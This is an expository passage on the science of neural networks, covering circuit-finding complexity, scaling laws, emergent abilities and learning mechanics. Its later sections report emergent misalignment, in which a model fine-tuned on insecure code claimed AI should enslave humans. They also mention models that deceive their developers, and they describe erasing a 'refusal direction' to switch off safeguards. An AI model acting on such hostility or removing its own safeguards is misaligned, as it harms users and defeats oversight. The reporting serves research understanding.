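Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of neurons that can produce a certain answer without the others. The researcher can easily check one set by switching off the other neurons and running the network. But a layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² possible sets, a number with 155 digits.

In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many problems of this kind are *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method that always solved one of them would also solve thousands of famous problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Some remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

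Like the proofs about market equilibrium, these results concern the worst cases. The networks people train may be easier to explain, because training may favour more regular ones. Nanda and colleagues found the circuit in their network by noticing wave patterns, without searching through sets of neurons.

The proofs also depend on the researcher's goal. It is much easier to find a set from which no single neuron can be removed without changing the answer. The researcher can start with all 512 neurons and keep removing any that the answer does not need, which takes at most about 131,000 tests. The resulting set may not be the smallest possible, but it may still show how the answer arises. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some other modest goals are also easy to reach.

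Even the smallest possible circuit might not explain how a trained network works. Hillis had a complete diagram of a 61-comparison sorting network, with almost no unnecessary comparisons, and still could not explain its arrangement.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes a way to find a small but important part of a model's activity. Its tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in the model's activity would change what it writes later. The tool averages this effect over many contexts, according to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026). If a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to write "France" across many contexts, the lens treats the pattern as standing for France, even when the model is not about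 to write the word.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the *J-space*. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a repost of Anthropic's summary, reports that the model can use a concept there for many different tasks. Once "France" is active, for instance, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what the summary calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

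The researchers compare the J-space to the *global workspace*. In this theory of consciousness, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a referee's report than to an independent replication. The comparison with the brain matters less here than the result of blocking the J-space, which is evidence about the model whether or not the theory is right.

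The J-space is a coarser description than a circuit, because it keeps the concepts a model could put into words and drops most of the other activity. If it proves accurate, researchers could read some of a model's reasoning without tracing every step. But the lens finds only what consistently affects the model's words, so the J-space could miss a harmful habit that works automatically, as grammar does.

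In the most recent review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the most important failures, such as a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers. This makes Anthropic's goal for 2027 look optimistic.

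Barez and colleagues also list several problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never become active, some duplicate others, and autoencoders that start from different random weights can find different features in the same model. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can give people false confidence. For example, a developer who has traced a hundred honest answers may trust the next one more than the evidence justifies.

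## Predicting a network from regularities of the whole

Before a company pays to train a large language model, it wants to know how good the model will be. Developers cannot trace the circuits of a model that does not exist yet, so they train much smaller models and extrapolate from the trend in their performance.

### Scaling laws

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, most of them with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted one formula to the results:

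*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

*L* is the *loss*, the error that training reduces. To calculate it, we take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) in a test text, drop the minus signs, and average the results, so lower is better. *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because the next token can't always be predicted. *A* and *a* determine how much a limited number of weights adds to the loss, and *B* and *b* do the same for limited data. This is a drastic coarse-graining, since it reduces billions of weights and trillions of tokens to two numbers, *N* and *D*.

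Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* as *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658. The table uses these estimates to compare two models that would take about the same compute to train, since training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 280 billion |
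| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 350 billion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Added by limited size | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Added by limited data | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 1.992 |

The formula predicts that the smaller model will perform better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, did outperform its Gopher, with 280 billion, when Chinchilla was trained with the same compute on four times as much data. Both models were far larger than those used to derive the formula.

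DeepMind had published different constants, including *E* = 1.6934 and *b* = 0.2849. They give Chinchilla an only slightly different loss, 1.92, but imply that developers should use about 70 training tokens per weight. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, as its two other methods recommended. Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify margins of error as narrow as those it published.

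They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their own fit implied about 20 tokens per weight. For two years, the best-known scaling law had been inconsistent with the model that made it famous. One of DeepMind's lead researchers then explained that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them.

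Many developers now depart from the recommended ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per weight.

The formula is less accurate when size and data are this far out of balance. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) traced errors of several per cent to its assumption that the two act independently. They let size and data interact by raising the sum of the two terms to a power. This cut the average error from 5.2 per cent to 0.7 for three runs much larger than those they had fitted. At the largest scale in a second collection of models, the error fell only from 2.5 per cent to 2.3. Even errors of a few per cent matter, because size and data account for only 0.16 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97.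 An error of 5 per cent in the total would be more than half of the part that developers can influence.

The classical laws also assume that a model trains on each piece of text once. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends them to cases where fresh text runs out and developers have to reuse what they have.

Researchers can miss a scaling law if they try too few settings at each model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that such laws "have yet to fully deliver" the inexpensive experiments researchers expected from them. The team fitted laws to models with only 4 to 34 million weights. At each size, they kept the best of several combinations of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations per size but found an accurate one with 256,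 although small errors still grew as they extrapolated.

### What the average hides

A model can gain an important ability while its average loss hardly changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005. A slight improvement in predicting commas could lower the average loss by the same amount.

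Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, performance jumped, got worse, went up and down, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret. The results also depended on the experimental set-up. On one test of common sense, the scores of one research group's models improved steadily, while those of another's rose and fell. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

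Loss is still informative, because models that reach the same loss after training on the same data tend to have the same abilities, according to work that Lourie and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper. A developer who has tested one such model therefore knows a lot about the others. But nobody has a general way to predict which abilities a model will gain when its loss falls below any seen so far. A scaling law is what Hayek called a pattern prediction, though far more exact than those economists can usually make.

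### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argued that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Markets and snowflakes are called emergent in a different sense, which has nothing to do with size.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while smoother measures of the same models improve gradually. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) simplifies the argument, noting that a steadily rising number can seem to shoot up when raised to a power.

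For example, six models of increasing size might do sums with ten-digit answers. If a model has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is its chance per digit raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
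| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

A researcher who counts only fully correct answers sees almost none from the first three models and then a huge leap at the end. Counting correct digits instead shows steady progress, from which the researcher could have predicted the leap. The leap still matters to anyone who needs the right answer, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues objected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some smooth scores do not measure the ability in question. Suppose a weak model gives each of four possible answers a probability of 5 per cent and the rest to irrelevant words, while a stronger one gives each answer 25 per cent. The right answer's probability has risen fivefold, but neither model does better than chance at choosing among the four. Du and colleagues also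 found abilities that appeared only once the loss fell below a certain point, even when measured with smooth scores.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also denies that the jumps disappear, and gives modular arithmetic and translation between French and English as counterexamples. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses another group, which thinks the supposedly new abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and the models' skill at learning a task from examples in the prompt.

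Changing the score therefore removes some jumps but not all. A finer score helps with forecasting only if researchers choose the right one before the jump, and they have no reliable way to do so. Looking inside a network may help, since Nanda and colleagues found that, in a network they trained to add, the method for adding had been developing long before performance suddenly improved.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

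A model's behaviour can also change dramatically while its size stays the same. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave well, and trained it further on 6,000 coding tasks whose sample answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The retrained model wrote insecure code, but it also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On questions selected to show the effect, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

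*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second comparison is more revealing because the flawed code was the same. The model's behaviour depended on whether the examples made whoever wrote the answers look malicious.

Experts do not seem to have expected this. Before publication, other researchers saw a list of possible experimental results with the real ones mixed in, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising. A scaling law would not have helped them predict this either, since the number of weights had not changed and 6,000 examples add almost nothing to the training data.

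In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and became more active after training on insecure code. Strengthening the feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They proposed that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text, and that the insecure code made it more likely to imitate a malicious one. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the change.

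*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow training as eroding a model's earlier safety training. Erosion may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's researchers also produced the effect in models that had no safety training.

### Reading and steering activity across many neurons

In *representation engineering*, researchers try to detect and change tendencies like these using patterns across many neurons, without working out the circuits behind them. Andy Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, introduced the name in 2023. Hendrycks and Hiscott later recommended this kind of research over tracing mechanisms.

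Suppose two neurons average 2 and 1 in activity when a model reads harmful requests, and 0 and 2 when it reads harmless ones. The difference between these averages, (2, −1), is a direction. A new request's score is the first neuron's activity times 2, minus the second's. Harmful requests score 3 on average and harmless ones −2. A request that produces activity of 1.5 and 1 scores 2, so the model represents it as harmful. A researcher can erase this signal by subtracting two-fifths of the direction from the request's activity, which leaves 0.7 and 1.4 and a score of zero.

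In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Erasing the direction made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. This regularity is simple for such large networks, and anyone who has the weights can use it to switch off a safeguard with little computation.

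The method picks up any difference between the two sets of prompts, so if the harmful requests also happened to be longer, the direction might partly measure length. Steering can also be unreliable. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the same direction could work well on some prompts and push the model the wrong way on others. Finding the refusal direction also doesn't explain how the model decided that a request was harmful.

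### A proposed theory of deep learning

Researchers found all these regularities by observation, much as Kepler found the laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an explanation from first principles is beginning to take shape. They call it *learning mechanics* and expect it to describe training through averages and other large-scale quantities, as physics describes a gas.

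Some of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, which only multiply and add. The two-neuron network whose weights began at 0.5 and 1 is a small example. Researchers can calculate in advance which of the many possible pairs of weights training will find. If the steps are very small, the square of the first weight minus the square of the second stays constant. This difference starts at 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and the only positive weights that keep it and have the required product of 1.5 are about 1.08 and 1.39. With the larger steps used earlier, the weights came close to these values, reaching 1.10 and 1.35.

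Larger networks follow less exact laws. One concerns *sharpness*, the curvature of the error in the direction where it curves most. If the error is shaped like a bowl with curvature *s*, and the learning rate is *η*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηs*. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 30, this is −0.5, so each step overshoots but halves the distance. With a curvature of 44 it is −1.2, so the weights swing further away each time. This happens whenever the curvature exceeds 2/*η*, which is 40 here. When researchers train real networks on all their data at once, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/*η* and stays there. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising, since the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, but they cannot yet fully explain why it climbs.

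Simon and colleagues also point out that very wide networks are often easier to analyse than ordinary ones, just as a gas with infinitely many particles is easier to analyse than a few molecules. Research on very wide networks led to a practical method for choosing a learning rate on a small model and then using it on a large one. Networks with different designs can also end up alike. For example, several image generators produced almost identical pictures from the same random starting noise. Language and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, though this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

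The theory should eventually predict how training proceeds, and the broad properties of a network's weights, internal activity and performance. One goal that Simon and colleagues hope to reach within a decade is to calculate the exponents of scaling laws before training any models. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, explains that this would be impressive because a single exponent depends on the data, the network's design and the training method. A correct prediction would therefore suggest that theorists had understood how these interact.

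Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of current language models fix the exponents for both size and data at one third, whatever the details of the text. Two months earlier, Simon and colleagues had written that the exponents did not look like simple fractions. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values, 0.35 and 0.37, each with a standard error of about 0.02, are compatible with one third. But Liu and Gore knew those values before they wrote, so a better test would be to predict the exponents for an unusual kind of data that nobody has tried.

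*Quick paper review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about the whole field, saying it has mostly explained facts that people already knew. The reviewer accepts that the method for transferring learning rates is useful, but notes that engineers could have found it by experiment or with simple models. Simon and colleagues answer that sciences usually take decades to develop, and that theories of separate parts of training can be useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model. This is a fair defence of the research, but it supports a more modest title than the one they chose.

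The reviewer's most serious objection is that learning mechanics does not try to discover what a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and think all three are necessary. Even if learning mechanics succeeds, a developer who wants to know whether some bad code has made a model malicious will still have to question the model or look inside it.
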